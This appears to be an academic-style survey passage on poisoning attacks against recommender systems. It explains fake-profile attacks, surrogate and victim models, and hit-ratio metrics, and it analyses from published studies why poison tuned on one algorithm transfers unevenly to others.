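# Why poisoning attacks tuned to one recommendation algorithm lose effect on others

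## How recommender poisoning works and how transfer is measured

A recommender system is software that uses records of past behaviour to pick a short list of items that each user of a shop, video site or social network might want next. Most platforms let anyone open an account, so some of those records can come from people who want to change the lists. A poisoning attack adds false data to the platform's training data. The false data are usually fake profiles, each listing the items that an attacker's account clicks, buys or rates, and the aim is usually to show a target item, such as the attacker's own product, to more users. The motive can be financial. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, cite a press report that ties each extra star in a product's rating to a 5 to 9 per cent rise in the seller's revenue.

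Platforms rarely disclose which algorithm they run, so attackers usually tune fake profiles on a stand-in, called the surrogate model, and then plant them on the platform, where its own model, the victim, trains on them. An attack transfers when it affects a victim that differs from the surrogate. In most published experiments, part of the effect survives the change of model and part disappears. The apparent loss depends on the pair of models and, to a surprising degree, on how researchers measure the effect. Some attacks affect the victim more than the surrogate.

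### From clicks to a ranking

Nearly all the systems in this literature use collaborative filtering, which *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes as predicting what a user will prefer from patterns of similarity across users and items. If two people have bought many of the same books, a book that only one of them owns is a decent guess for the other. The system needs data on other people's behaviour rather than descriptions of the books. Attackers can exploit this because accounts unknown to a user help decide what that user sees.

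The behaviour in question is mostly implicit feedback, meaning clicks, views and purchases rather than star ratings. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2017) represents it as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with a 1 where the user interacted with the item and a 0 everywhere else. A 1 does not prove that the user liked the item, and a 0 is even more ambiguous, since the user may dislike the item or may never have come across it. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) adds that the items a system should recommend in future are all among the current 0s. Every model therefore needs a way to handle the 0s, and much of the difference between the model families lies in how they do this.

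Item-based collaborative filtering (ItemCF) is the oldest of the algorithms that poisoning attacks commonly target. It treats two items as similar when the same users clicked both, for instance by dividing the number of users who clicked both by the number who clicked either. It then recommends the items most similar to those a user has already clicked. A fake profile that contains the target item and another item directly increases the number of users who clicked both.

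Weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF), the most common surrogate in these studies, gives every user and every item a vector, a list of perhaps 128 numbers. The score of an item for a user is the inner product of their vectors: multiply the two lists position by position and add up. Training picks the vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{u,i} w_{ui}\,\big(x_{ui}-P_u^{\top}Q_i\big)^2+\lambda\big(\|P\|^2+\|Q\|^2\big)$$

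Here $x_{ui}$ is the table's entry for user $u$ and item $i$, $P_u$ and $Q_i$ are their vectors, and $P$ and $Q$ are the full sets of user and item vectors. The weight $w_{ui}$ makes a mistake on a click count more than a mistake on a blank, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large numbers. The penalty matters because a model free to fit the table exactly would, as Rendle and colleagues observe, score every blank 0 and so be unable to rank the blanks.

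Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), proposed by Rendle and colleagues, trains a model to rank items instead of reproducing 1s and 0s. It takes a user, an item the user clicked and an item the user did not click, and adjusts the model so that the clicked item scores higher than the other. Strictly speaking, BPR is a training method and not a model, and Rendle and colleagues apply it to both matrix factorisation and a nearest-neighbour method. "BPR" in an attack paper's list of victims usually refers to the factorisation version. A WRMF surrogate and a BPR victim can therefore have the same scoring rule but different training objectives.

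Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) keeps the two vectors but feeds them into a neural network, which learns from the data how to combine them into a score. Ordinary matrix factorisation is a special case of NCF, as He and colleagues show. Collaborative metric learning (CML), another victim model, ranks items by their distance from the user in the vector space, nearest first.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. ItemAE, which Tang and colleagues proposed as a surrogate, takes one column of the click matrix, the record of which users clicked one item, and returns a score for that item for every user. Mult-VAE, the model of Liang and colleagues, takes one row, a single user's click history, and returns a probability for every item. These probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one item's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.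 Mult-VAE keeps no separate vector for each user, so a fake account can affect a real user's recommendations only through the weights of the shared network.

Graph models treat the table as a network with a link wherever a user clicked an item. In LightGCN, which He, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, built by stripping an earlier graph model of parts that did not help, each user's vector at the next layer is a weighted sum of the vectors of the items that the user clicked:

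$$\mathbf{e}_u^{(k+1)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\,\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}$$

$N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ clicked, $N_i$ the set of users who clicked item $i$, and $k$ the layer number. Item vectors follow the same rule with users and items swapped. The model combines the vectors from all layers, normally by averaging them, and scores each user-item pair by the inner product of their vectors. After two layers, a user's vector reflects other users who clicked some of the same items, and fake accounts are part of the graph like any others. SGL and SimGCL add a second training task to this design, contrastive learning, which trains the model to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same user or item. SimGCL creates the altered versions by adding noise.

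### The attack as two nested problems

The first attacks followed fixed recipes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, list several, among them schemes that pair the target item with popular items to strengthen the link between them. Recipes like these need no surrogate, because nobody tunes them on anything. The question of transfer in its present form arrived with attacks that choose the fake clicks by optimisation, and those have two levels. In the notation of Tang and colleagues, with a superscript $s$ added here to mark everything that belongs to the surrogate, the outer level is

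$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(R^{s}_{\theta^*}\big)$$

and the inner level is

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}^{s}_{\text{train}}\big(X,R^{s}_{\theta}\big)+\mathcal{L}^{s}_{\text{train}}\big(\hat X,\hat R^{s}_{\theta}\big)\Big]$$

$X$ is the table of real clicks, and $\hat X$ is the block of fake rows, the only thing the attacker controls. $\theta$ contains all the numbers that training can adjust, such as the vectors in WRMF. $R^{s}_{\theta}$ holds the surrogate's scores for every item for the real users, and $\hat R^{s}_{\theta}$ holds the same for the fake users. $\mathcal{L}^{s}_{\text{train}}$ is the surrogate's ordinary training loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the clicks. The inner line describes a platform training its model as usual on data that include the fake rows, and $\theta^*$ is the resulting trained model.

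$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, and it looks at real users only. For a single target item $k$, Tang and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(R)=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{\exp(r_{uk})}{\sum_{i}\exp(r_{ui})}$$

where the sum runs over the real users and $r_{ui}$ is the score of item $i$ for user $u$. The fraction is the target's share of the user's total score, after a transformation that makes all scores positive, so the loss falls as the target climbs above the other items. The attacker also works to a budget. A common one, in both the 2020 study and Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, is one fake account for every hundred real users, and Xie and colleagues also cap each fake profile at the number of items that an average real user has.

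Trying every combination is hopeless. On Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at places that Tang and colleagues cut down to 13,100 users and 14,000 venues, the budget of 131 fake accounts leaves about 1.8 million separate yes-or-no decisions. So the attacker goes step by step: start from some set of fake profiles, train the surrogate on real and fake data together, measure the attack loss, and compute its gradient, which gives for each fake entry the direction of change that would lower the loss. Then adjust the entries, round them back to 0s and 1s, retrain and repeat. (Computing this gradient exactly costs a great deal of memory and time, and Tang and colleagues show that earlier attacks left out part of it.)

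An attacker who knew the platform's model would replace $s$ in the formulas with $v$, for victim. Xie and colleagues first state the problem for the victim, then substitute the surrogate. The attacker's goal stays the same, but the substitution changes the scoring rule and the training loss, which account for most of the differences between recommenders.

The attacker then contributes only the fake rows $\hat X$, not the surrogate's trained parameters. The victim trains from scratch on the combined data, with its own loss and treatment of blank entries. The attacker has seen how the fake rows affect the surrogate and hopes they will affect the victim in much the same way. Tang and colleagues expect this to happen when the two models share similar properties. Xie and colleagues are less confident, writing that transfer to other victims "remains uncertain and largely uncontrolled".

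### What the attacker knows

Researchers use the labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Usually, a white-box attacker knows the victim model fully, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. But some attackers have the real click data without knowing the model. Tang and colleagues call this setting "black-box", while Xie and colleagues call it "gray-box". A reader comparing the two papers by label would wrongly conclude that the attacker in the earlier paper, by Tang and colleagues, had the harder task.

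Both papers defend the assumption that the attacker has the data. Tang and colleagues note that Amazon ratings and Twitter follows are public, and Xie and colleagues point to open programming interfaces and scraping. The assumption is still generous. Wang and colleagues describe real attackers as having limited knowledge of both the training data and the algorithm, and they review attacks built for partial data or none. Other attackers can query the live system and learn from its outputs, which is a different kind of knowledge. A label for an attack therefore has to come with a statement of whether the attacker had the clicks, the type of model, its trained parameters or its outputs.

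"White-box" has another use in this field that matters for transfer. Tang and colleagues apply it to tests in which the surrogate and victim are the same model, and they criticise earlier work on optimised attacks for running only such tests. A clearer name is a matched attack, one whose surrogate is of the same type as the victim. It shows what the attack can do when the attacker guesses the platform's model correctly, which gives a baseline for measuring how much effect is lost when the guess is wrong.

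### Hit ratio and NDCG

The standard measure of success is the hit ratio at K, or HR@K: the share of real users who find a target item among their top K recommendations. Attackers in these experiments usually promote a small set of targets at once, often five, and this opens the door to two definitions. Write $U$ for the real users, $T$ for the target items and $L_u^K$ for the top K items on the list of user $u$. Tang and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, count a hit when at least one target appears:

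$$\text{HR@K}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[\,T\cap L_u^K\neq\varnothing\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the list contains any target and 0 if it contains none. The survey by Wang and colleagues averages over targets as well as users:

$$\text{HR@K}=\frac{1}{|U|\,|T|}\sum_{u\in U}\big|\,T\cap L_u^K\,\big|$$

Suppose 100 users out of 1,000 each see exactly one of five targets. The hit ratio is 10 per cent by the first formula and 2 per cent by the second. The two formulas give the same result when there is only one target. Figures in later chapters use the at-least-one definition unless otherwise noted.

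The hit ratio ignores position. A target in twentieth place counts for as much at K = 20 as a target in first place, though far fewer people will scroll down to it. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) corrects for this. For each user it adds up

$$\text{DCG}_u\text{@K}=\sum_{m=1}^{K}\frac{\text{rel}_m}{\log_2(m+1)}$$

where $m$ is the position on the list and $\text{rel}_m$ is 1 if the item there is a target and 0 if not. A target in first place adds 1, in third place 0.5, and in twentieth place about 0.23. The measure then divides by the highest total possible, with all the targets at the top of the list, and averages over users. With five targets that highest total is about 2.95, so even a user who sees one target in first place contributes only 0.34. NDCG figures for attacks therefore look tiny next to hit ratios: on unpoisoned MovieLens data, Xie and colleagues report 0.0614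 for HR@20 and 0.0063 for NDCG@20, for the same model and the same targets.

The effect of an attack is the increase in either number over its value before the attack. This baseline matters because popular items reach some users without any attack. In one test by Tang and colleagues, the popular targets were already in the top 50 for between 10 and 15 per cent of users, depending on the victim model. The choice of K also matters, since a longer list is easier to get into. The 2020 study used 50 on Gowalla and the 2026 study mostly used 20, so their raw hit ratios can't be compared directly, even on the same dataset.

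### The same poison on many victims, or many poisons on the same victim

Researchers measure whether an attack transfers in two ways, which papers often conflate. The more common way is to tune one set of fake profiles, train several victim models on it and compare the gains. Xie and colleagues open their paper with such a test, in which poison tuned on WRMF raises the hit ratio most on WRMF and less on the other models they tried. The mismatch between models may explain the difference, but victims also differ in how easily any poison affects them, and a comparison across victims can't separate the two effects. Reporting gains as percentages of the clean hit ratio complicates the comparison further, because a gain of one percentage point doubles a hit ratio of 1 per cent but raises one of 20 per cent by only a twentieth.

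The other way is to hold the victim fixed and change the surrogate. Train the victim once on poison tuned for a different model and once on poison tuned for its own type, and take the ratio of the two gains:

$$\text{share of effect kept}=\frac{\text{HR}_v(\hat X_s)-\text{HR}_v(\text{clean})}{\text{HR}_v(\hat X_v)-\text{HR}_v(\text{clean})}$$

$\text{HR}_v$ is the hit ratio measured on victim $v$, $\hat X_s$ is the poison tuned on the surrogate $s$, and $\hat X_v$ is the poison tuned on a model of the victim's type. A value of 1 means the attack lost none of its effect by being tuned on the wrong model, and 0 means it lost all of it. The victim's susceptibility affects both the numerator and the denominator, so it largely cancels.

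The answers can be far apart. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each have a clean hit ratio of 5 per cent, and an attacker tunes an attack on A.

| Victim | Hit ratio, clean | With poison tuned on A | With poison tuned on the victim's own type | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 9% | 9% | 1 (matched) |
| B | 5% | 11% | 17% | 0.5 |
| C | 5% | 6% | 6% | 1 |

Transfer loss is the difference, on the same victim model, between the effect of a poison tuned on that victim and the effect of one tuned on another model. For example, a poison tuned on model A might gain 4 points on A, 6 on B and 1 on C. If a poison tuned on B would gain 12 points on B, the attacker has lost half of the available effect by tuning on A, and the 6-point gain is large only because B is easy to poison. If a poison tuned on C would also gain only 1 point on C, the attacker has lost nothing by tuning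 on A, and the gain is small because C is hard to poison. Comparing the raw gains across victims would wrongly suggest that the attack transfers very well to B and fails to transfer to C.

Comparing the gains themselves is useful to a platform that wants to know which of its candidate models a given attack would hurt most, and to an attacker who has one set of profiles and doesn't know which algorithm they will reach. Explaining why attacks lose effect on other algorithms requires the share, because only the share separates the effect of the mismatch between algorithms from the victim's own vulnerability.

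This share is harder to measure because it requires a matched attack for every victim, and few studies tune attacks on more than one or two types of model. Tang and colleagues tuned on WRMF and ItemAE, and Xie and colleagues on WRMF and LightGCN, so the share is available only for those victims in their experiments. For NCF, ItemCF or SGL, readers can only compare results across victims, and that comparison is ambiguous.

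The ratio can exceed 1, because the attacker's search is approximate and a matched attack is not guaranteed to be the best one possible. It falls below 0 if the mismatched poison leaves the target worse off than before. When the matched gain is small, a little noise in any of the three measurements can change the ratio greatly. The attack method, budget and target items must be the same in the numerator and denominator, or the ratio will also reflect those differences. "Same type" is a loose term. Tang and colleagues trained WRMF surrogates with two different optimisers and got poison of very different strength, although the two attacks also differed in how they computed the gradient.

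## Attacks designed for one type of recommender and tried on others

Researchers compared algorithms under attack long before anyone tuned fake profiles by optimisation. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, planted the same hand-written profiles in two kinds of nearest-neighbour recommender and got very different results. Later researchers built profiles around one scoring rule, the formula that turns stored ratings into a recommendation score, and tried them on recommenders with a different rule. In several of those tests, the attack had a larger effect on the other recommender than on the one it was designed for. However, the advantage of the carefully built profiles over random ones tended to shrink.

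### User neighbours and item neighbours

Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings by 7,463 users of the film recommendation site MovieLens. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts, each of which gave 22 target films five stars and rated every other film in the catalogue. "RandomBot" accounts drew those other ratings at random around 3.6, the average for the whole site. "AverageBot" accounts drew them around each film's own average, which made them look more like real users. This resemblance helps most against an algorithm that compares users.

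The user-user algorithm does exactly that. To predict how user $u$ would rate film $i$, it takes the 20 people who have rated the film and whose past ratings correlate best with those of $u$, and computes

$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}|w_{u,v}|}$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the average rating that $u$ gives, $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between $u$ and neighbour $v$, and $r_{v,i}$ is the neighbour's rating of the film. A RandomBot's own average is about 3.6, so its five stars for the target count as +1.4. If such accounts take all 20 places, the prediction becomes the user's own average plus 1.4. Obscure films make this easy, since few real users compete for the places.

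The item-item algorithm compares films instead:

$$p_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_{j} s_{i,j}\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j}|s_{i,j}|}$$

Here $j$ runs over the 20 films most similar to $i$ among those that $u$ has rated, and $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity. Every rating in this formula comes from the user, so the fake accounts can only change the similarities, which determine which of the user's ratings the algorithm averages and how much weight each gets. Because Lam and Riedl's version ignores negative similarities, the prediction can't exceed the highest rating that the user gave to any of those films.

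With 100 AverageBots, the predicted rating of the targets rose by 1.30 stars on user-user and 0.47 on item-item. With 100 RandomBots, it rose by 0.83 and 0.07. RandomBots probably had so little effect on item-item because of how it measures similarity. It subtracts each account's average rating before comparing two films. An AverageBot rates both the target and well-liked films above its own average, so the target comes to resemble films that people rate highly. A RandomBot's ratings follow no such pattern, so they don't make the target resemble any particular films.

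Lam and Riedl also counted how many targets reached the top 40, because half of all searches on MovieLens ended within 40 films. Adding 100 AverageBots raised the average number of the 22 targets on a list from 0.57 to about 11.5 on user-user, and from 0.24 to about 0.5 on item-item. RandomBots raised the item-item average further, to about 0.8, although they had hardly moved the predictions. When 100 RandomBots gave the targets the lowest rating to push them down the lists, the targets appeared on item-item lists more than four times as often as before. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, though in small trials they had seen attacks raise a film for some users and lower it for others.

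One reviewer suspected that user-user did badly only because fake accounts easily displace good neighbours when there are just 20. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500 neighbours and found little difference, though the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack. They advised operators to prefer item-item, but based this advice on only two attack recipes, and they remark that the attacks known at the time were aimed mainly at user-user filtering and its relatives. An attacker who set out to raise item similarities might have done better against item-item.

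### Profiles optimised for one scoring rule

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, chose the fake ratings by optimisation. Their recommender draws a link between a user and each item the user rated, then sends a random walk out from the user. At each step the walk returns to the start with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise moves along a link, preferring links with high ratings. The long-run chance of finding the walk at each node solves

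$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u+\alpha\,e_u$$

where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving from node to node and $e_u$ marks the starting user. The system recommends the unrated items with the highest values in $p_u$.

For a fake account to help, the walk has to go from the real user to an item that both accounts rated, then to the fake account, then to the target. The attacker has to choose these shared items, called filler items, so that many real users have such a path. Fang and colleagues add fake accounts one at a time. For each one, they follow the gradient of a loss that falls as the target's probability overtakes those of the items on real users' lists. They keep the ten items with the largest weights as filler, give the target the top rating, and draw each filler rating from that item's own distribution so that the account looks ordinary.

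The attacker knew all the ratings throughout. Fang and colleagues first let the attacker also know the restart probability $\alpha$, set at 0.3, and then changed it on the victim. The attack worked best when the victim also used 0.3 and worse at every other value they tried, though it still did much better than untuned attacks. This may be because, under the formula, a path with two extra steps carries about half the weight of the direct one when $\alpha$ is 0.3 (0.7 squared), but only a twenty-fifth when it is 0.8 (0.2 squared). Filler items that rely on these longer paths would therefore have almost no effect on a victim using 0.8, even though it runs the same algorithm as one using 0.3.

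In the harder test, matrix factorisation replaced the graph recommender. The table shows the share of users who saw the target in their top ten when targets were chosen at random and the number of fake accounts was 3 per cent of the number of real users.

| Data and victim | Clean | Random profiles | Profiles tuned on the graph model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, graph | 0.22% | 0.38% | 1.34% |
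| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | 1.04% | 1.44% | 1.69% |
| Amazon video, graph | 0.19% | 14.56% | 18.28% |
| Amazon video, matrix factorisation | 0.01% | 57.71% | 57.67% |

On the Amazon data, the tuned attack gained about three times as much on matrix factorisation as on the graph model it was tuned on, but random profiles gained just as much there. On MovieLens, the tuned attack's gain shrank from 1.12 to 0.65 percentage points, and its lead over random profiles from 0.96 to 0.25. When fake accounts made up only 1 per cent of users, that lead disappeared on MovieLens too. Fang and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers to matrix factorisation and that all the attacks they tried transfer about equally well. The second finding considerably weakens the first. Most of the transferred gain came from many accounts giving the target a top rating, and the choice of filler items added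 little.

Fang and colleagues say the gain on Amazon is so large because matrix factorisation does better with items that have many ratings, and the attack turns the target into such an item. The rating counts support this. The average Amazon item had between four and five ratings and the attacker added about 150, whereas the average MovieLens film had about 59 and the attacker added 28. Fang and colleagues also describe the Amazon gain, in the test with 1 per cent fake accounts, as 4,000 times the clean hit ratio. That figure is less informative, because a clean ratio of 0.01 per cent amounts to half a user out of 5,073.

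Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, returned to user-based filtering and built an attack, UNAttack, for it. In their version, the system first finds the $K$ users most similar to $u$ and then adds up the ratings that those neighbours gave to an item, each multiplied by the neighbour's similarity to $u$. A fake account has no influence on $u$ unless it is among the $K$ nearest of all users, including the many who never rated the target. UNAttack therefore minimises a loss with two parts. For a fake account $f$, the part that deals with neighbours is

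$$\text{loss}_1=\sum_{v\in S(u,K)}\sigma\,(s_{uv}-s_{uf})$$

where $S(u,K)$ is the current set of neighbours, $s$ is similarity and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It falls as the fake account becomes more similar to $u$ than the present neighbours are. The other part has the same form and falls as the target's score passes those of the items on the user's list.

Chen and colleagues then planted the finished profiles in two models that don't use neighbours: BPR with matrix factorisation, and NCF, which scores items with a neural network. They also tested random profiles and a co-visitation attack, which picks items that people often rate together with the target. Other researchers had designed the co-visitation attack for recommenders based on association rules. These are the hit ratios in the top 20 with fake accounts at 2 per cent of users.

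| Data | Victim | Clean | Random profiles | Co-visitation | UNAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | User-based | 0.58% | 1.07% | 3.14% | 12.74% |
| FilmTrust | BPR | 0.12% | 0.79% | 21.64% | 25.65% |
| FilmTrust | NCF | 0.11% | 3.12% | 9.81% | 22.23% |
| MovieLens | User-based | 0.57% | 0.57% | 4.69% | 9.11% |
| MovieLens | BPR | 0.52% | 1.73% | 1.89% | 2.47% |
| MovieLens | NCF | 0.79% | 1.54% | 1.69% | 2.47% |
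| Amazon video | User-based | 0.36% | 4.29% | 10.35% | 17.94% |
| Amazon video | BPR | 0.33% | 1.32% | 34.43% | 40.82% |
| Amazon video | NCF | 0.55% | 6.52% | 16.57% | 32.60% |

All the attacks carried over at this size, although with only 0.5 per cent fake accounts the random profiles did nothing on MovieLens. On FilmTrust, a set of film ratings, and on the Amazon data, UNAttack gained about twice as much on BPR as on user-based filtering, and nearly as much again on NCF. On MovieLens it kept less than a quarter of its gain on either model. MovieLens is again the set where the target already has many ratings and the fake accounts add few. (The user-based rows are for randomly chosen targets. Chen and colleagues don't state how they chose the targets for the other two models, so the comparison is approximate.)

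They explain the transfer by what the models learn. Nearly all collaborative filtering relies on correlations between users' histories, and different algorithms may pick up similar correlations, so an account close to many real users under one algorithm will also be close to them under another. UNAttack and co-visitation beat random profiles by a wide margin on both new models in the FilmTrust and Amazon tests, which is good evidence for this explanation. But Fang and colleagues, who also tried co-visitation, had found no such margin on their own Amazon data. The two teams used different versions of matrix factorisation, different subsets of the data and different list lengths, and either result may depend on those choices.

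Chen and colleagues also report that NCF resists attack better than BPR, which they attribute to its mix of linear and non-linear parts. They cite the Amazon data, where the hit ratio rose to 59 times its clean value on NCF and about 123 times on BPR. More than half of that difference arises because NCF already showed the targets to more users before the attack. The gains were 32.1 percentage points on NCF and 40.5 on BPR. On MovieLens the two models ended level, and on FilmTrust random profiles had more effect on NCF than on BPR. NCF was somewhat less vulnerable to UNAttack on two datasets, which does not establish that it is more robust in general.

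Chen and colleagues found that changing only the similarity measure also affected how well attacks worked. In user-based filtering, every attack did worse with Euclidean distance than with cosine or Pearson similarity. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two rating vectors, so a fake profile with few ratings can match a user with hundreds. Euclidean distance also counts every rating that the two accounts don't share. Chen and colleagues say that fake users resemble real ones in direction, but that attackers struggle to reduce the distance between them.

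### A small mismatch and a wide one

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked NeuMF, a version of NCF with two branches. One branch multiplies user and item vectors as ordinary matrix factorisation does, the other passes a second pair of vectors through several network layers, and a final layer combines the two. Because retraining such a network for every small change to a fake profile would take too long, they trained a copy of the victim, called the poison model, first normally and then with an extra term that rewards recommending the target. They used this altered model to predict which items a new fake account would like, and took the top 30 as the filler items. An item's chance of selection drops each time an account uses it, which keeps the profiles varied.

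To test transfer, they changed the number of layers in the victim and kept the fake profiles the same. This is a very mild mismatch, because the victim still has the same matrix-factorisation branch, the same kind of second branch and the same training data. The table shows the gain in each victim's top-ten hit ratio over its clean value, in percentage points.

| Data and targets | Fake accounts | Tuned, same depth | Tuned, other depth | Random, same depth | Random, other depth |
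|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, random | 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| MovieLens, random | 5% | 1.26 | 1.27 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 1% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 5% | 2.06 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Last.fm, random | 1% | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Last.fm, random | 5% | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 1% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
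| Last.fm, unpopular | 5% | 1.58 | 1.83 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

For random targets on MovieLens, the change of depth made almost no difference. The random profiles help to interpret the larger changes because they were tuned to neither depth. For unpopular films with 5 per cent fake accounts, the tuned gain fell by a third, while the random profiles gained slightly more than before. The new victim was no harder to poison in general, so the drop seems to come from the mismatch in depth. On Last.fm, a music dataset, the tuned gain for random targets at 1 per cent fell by 70 per cent, but the random profiles also lost more than a third of their gain, so part of the fall came from the new victim being harder to poison. The Last.fm gains are small enough to distrust. The dataset has 701 users, so a gain of 0.13 points is less than one person, although Huang and colleagues averaged it over ten targets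 and thirty training runs.

With 5 per cent fake accounts on Last.fm, the attack on random targets raised the hit ratio by 9.1 times its clean value at the original depth and by 22.8 times at the new depth. The multiple rose because the new victim's clean hit ratio was lower, at 0.09 per cent instead of 0.24. The gain in percentage points fell slightly, so the higher multiple is not evidence that the attack grew stronger when it transferred.

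Huang and colleagues also tested NeuMF with fake profiles from an earlier attack designed for matrix factorisation. At the original depth these did worse than the purpose-built profiles in every test, though at the new depth they did slightly better for random targets on Last.fm with 1 per cent fake accounts. The team suggests that an attack designed for a linear product of vectors can't account for NeuMF's extra non-linear layers. That may be right, but the earlier attack may also be weak on this data whichever recommender it targets, since it often did little better than random profiles and did worse than them on a larger MovieLens set (0.60 against 0.69 per cent for random targets).

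Moosleitner, Specht and Zangerle (2021), in *Co-rating Attacks on Recommendation Algorithms*, tested a simple attack on a wide range of algorithms. They picked one user of the small MovieLens dataset to influence. A single accomplice account then gave high ratings to the target film and to a film that user had given five stars. They added this pair of ratings up to 100 times, retraining after each addition, and tracked the target's average rank over all users. The accomplice was a new account, the most active real user, or the real user most similar to the chosen one. The goal was either to push a film into the top ten or to pull a film down by at least ten places.

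With a fresh account, the push succeeded only on co-clustering, an algorithm that groups users and items together, and it took only a few steps. The team had expected the grouping to make this algorithm harder to attack than nearest-neighbour methods. With the most active user's account, the target came close to the top ten on two nearest-neighbour methods, and with the most similar user's account it reached the top ten on both. It also did so on SlopeOne, which predicts from the average difference between people's ratings of two films, although the fresh account had not moved it there at all. On the two matrix-factorisation methods, SVD and NMF, the target rose and fell but never held a stable place near the top. The algorithms' order of vulnerability was partly different for pulls. A fresh account pulled a film well down on NMF but hardly moved it on SVD, and the two real users' accounts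 had almost no effect on either.

The scoring rules explain the gap between fresh and established accounts. An account with two ratings overlaps only with users who rated at least one of those two films. An established account connects the target with everything its owner has rated, and both neighbour similarity and SlopeOne's rating differences use these connections.

Moosleitner and colleagues measure each algorithm's "attackability" as the average change in the target's rank per step. In the formula as printed, the intermediate ranks cancel, leaving the last rank minus the first, divided by the number of steps. The score therefore doesn't show whether an attack took effect after three ratings or after ninety. The highest push score in their table, 10.50, is for an attack they count as a failure, on NMF with the most similar user as accomplice. Their plots of rank against number of ratings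 better support their finding that the effort an attack needs depends on the algorithm, though all the plots come from one chosen user and one dataset.

### Why a tuned profile can lose its edge

In a system that uses each user's 30 most similar accounts, a fake profile's rating of the target counts for a real user only if the profile is among those 30. When an attack is tuned for neighbour similarity, filler items that raise the profile's similarity slightly can therefore change the outcome for many users. A random walk has no such cut-off, but it depends on particular chains of links, and the attacker can choose filler items that create chains that lead to the target.

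Matrix factorisation has neither neighbours nor paths. Under the WRMF objective, if the user vectors stay fixed, the best vector for the target item $t$ is

$$Q_t=\Big(\sum_u w_{ut}P_uP_u^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_u w_{ut}\,x_{ut}\,P_u$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the other symbols are those of the WRMF formula. The entry $x_{ut}$ is 0 for everyone who did not click the target, so the last sum contains only the vectors of those who did. When most of them are fake, the fake accounts' vectors largely decide where the target ends up. Each of those vectors is in turn a combination of the vectors of the items in the profile. The filler list thus reaches real users only through a short list of numbers, and two quite different lists that lead to similar numbers will do about the same for the target. An attacker who worked hard to get accounts over a similarity threshold, or to open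 a path, may end up with a vector no better than the one that random items would have given. The attacks on Gowalla that compute gradients through WRMF work on these vectors directly.

The same formula shows how an attack can become more effective on a model that its designers never considered. Every real user's score for the target depends on the same vector $Q_t$, so shifting it changes the score even for users who have no item in common with any fake account. In a neighbour-based system, the fake accounts don't affect those users' scores. When the target has few genuine ratings, almost any set of fake accounts can move $Q_t$ a long way, which fits the large gains on the sparse Amazon data. The models attacked in these experiments were other versions of matrix factorisation with different training losses, so WRMF's formula can only indicate the mechanism.

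### What the experiments could not separate

Each of these studies tested the same profiles on several recommenders, but none retuned the attack for each new one, so the share of its effect that an attack keeps when transferred is unknown. UNAttack was less effective on NCF than on BPR, and Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to NCF's design. On FilmTrust, however, random profiles were more effective on NCF than on BPR, so a poor fit between UNAttack's profiles and NCF is at least as likely an explanation there.

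A high gain is sometimes easier to interpret than a low one, because it limits how much more a matched attack could have gained. On the Amazon data, Fang and colleagues' attack reached 57.7 per cent of the users of a matrix-factorisation system. No attack can reach more than 100 per cent, so the profiles achieved at least 57.7 per cent of the best possible attack's gain. On MovieLens the gain was 0.65 points, and a matched attack might have gained the same or fifty times as much.

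Huang and colleagues came closest to holding the victim model fixed, by testing both the older matrix-factorisation attack and their own on NeuMF. On the larger MovieLens set, the older attack achieved 52 per cent of the gain of their purpose-built attack, while random profiles achieved 63 per cent. The two attacks differ in how they search for profiles as well as in the model they search on, so the 52 per cent figure reflects both differences.

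## The 2020 Gowalla experiment with six victim models

Tang and colleagues ran the first careful study of how well gradient-tuned attacks transfer. They tuned fake profiles on WRMF and on ItemAE, then measured the effect on six victim models, including one of each type. For those two victims, readers can compare poison tuned for the victim's own type with poison tuned for the other, which no earlier study allowed. Later studies have used the attack as a reference point, including one by Xie and colleagues, who call it RevAdv and retested it in 2026.

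### Testing an attack on its own surrogate

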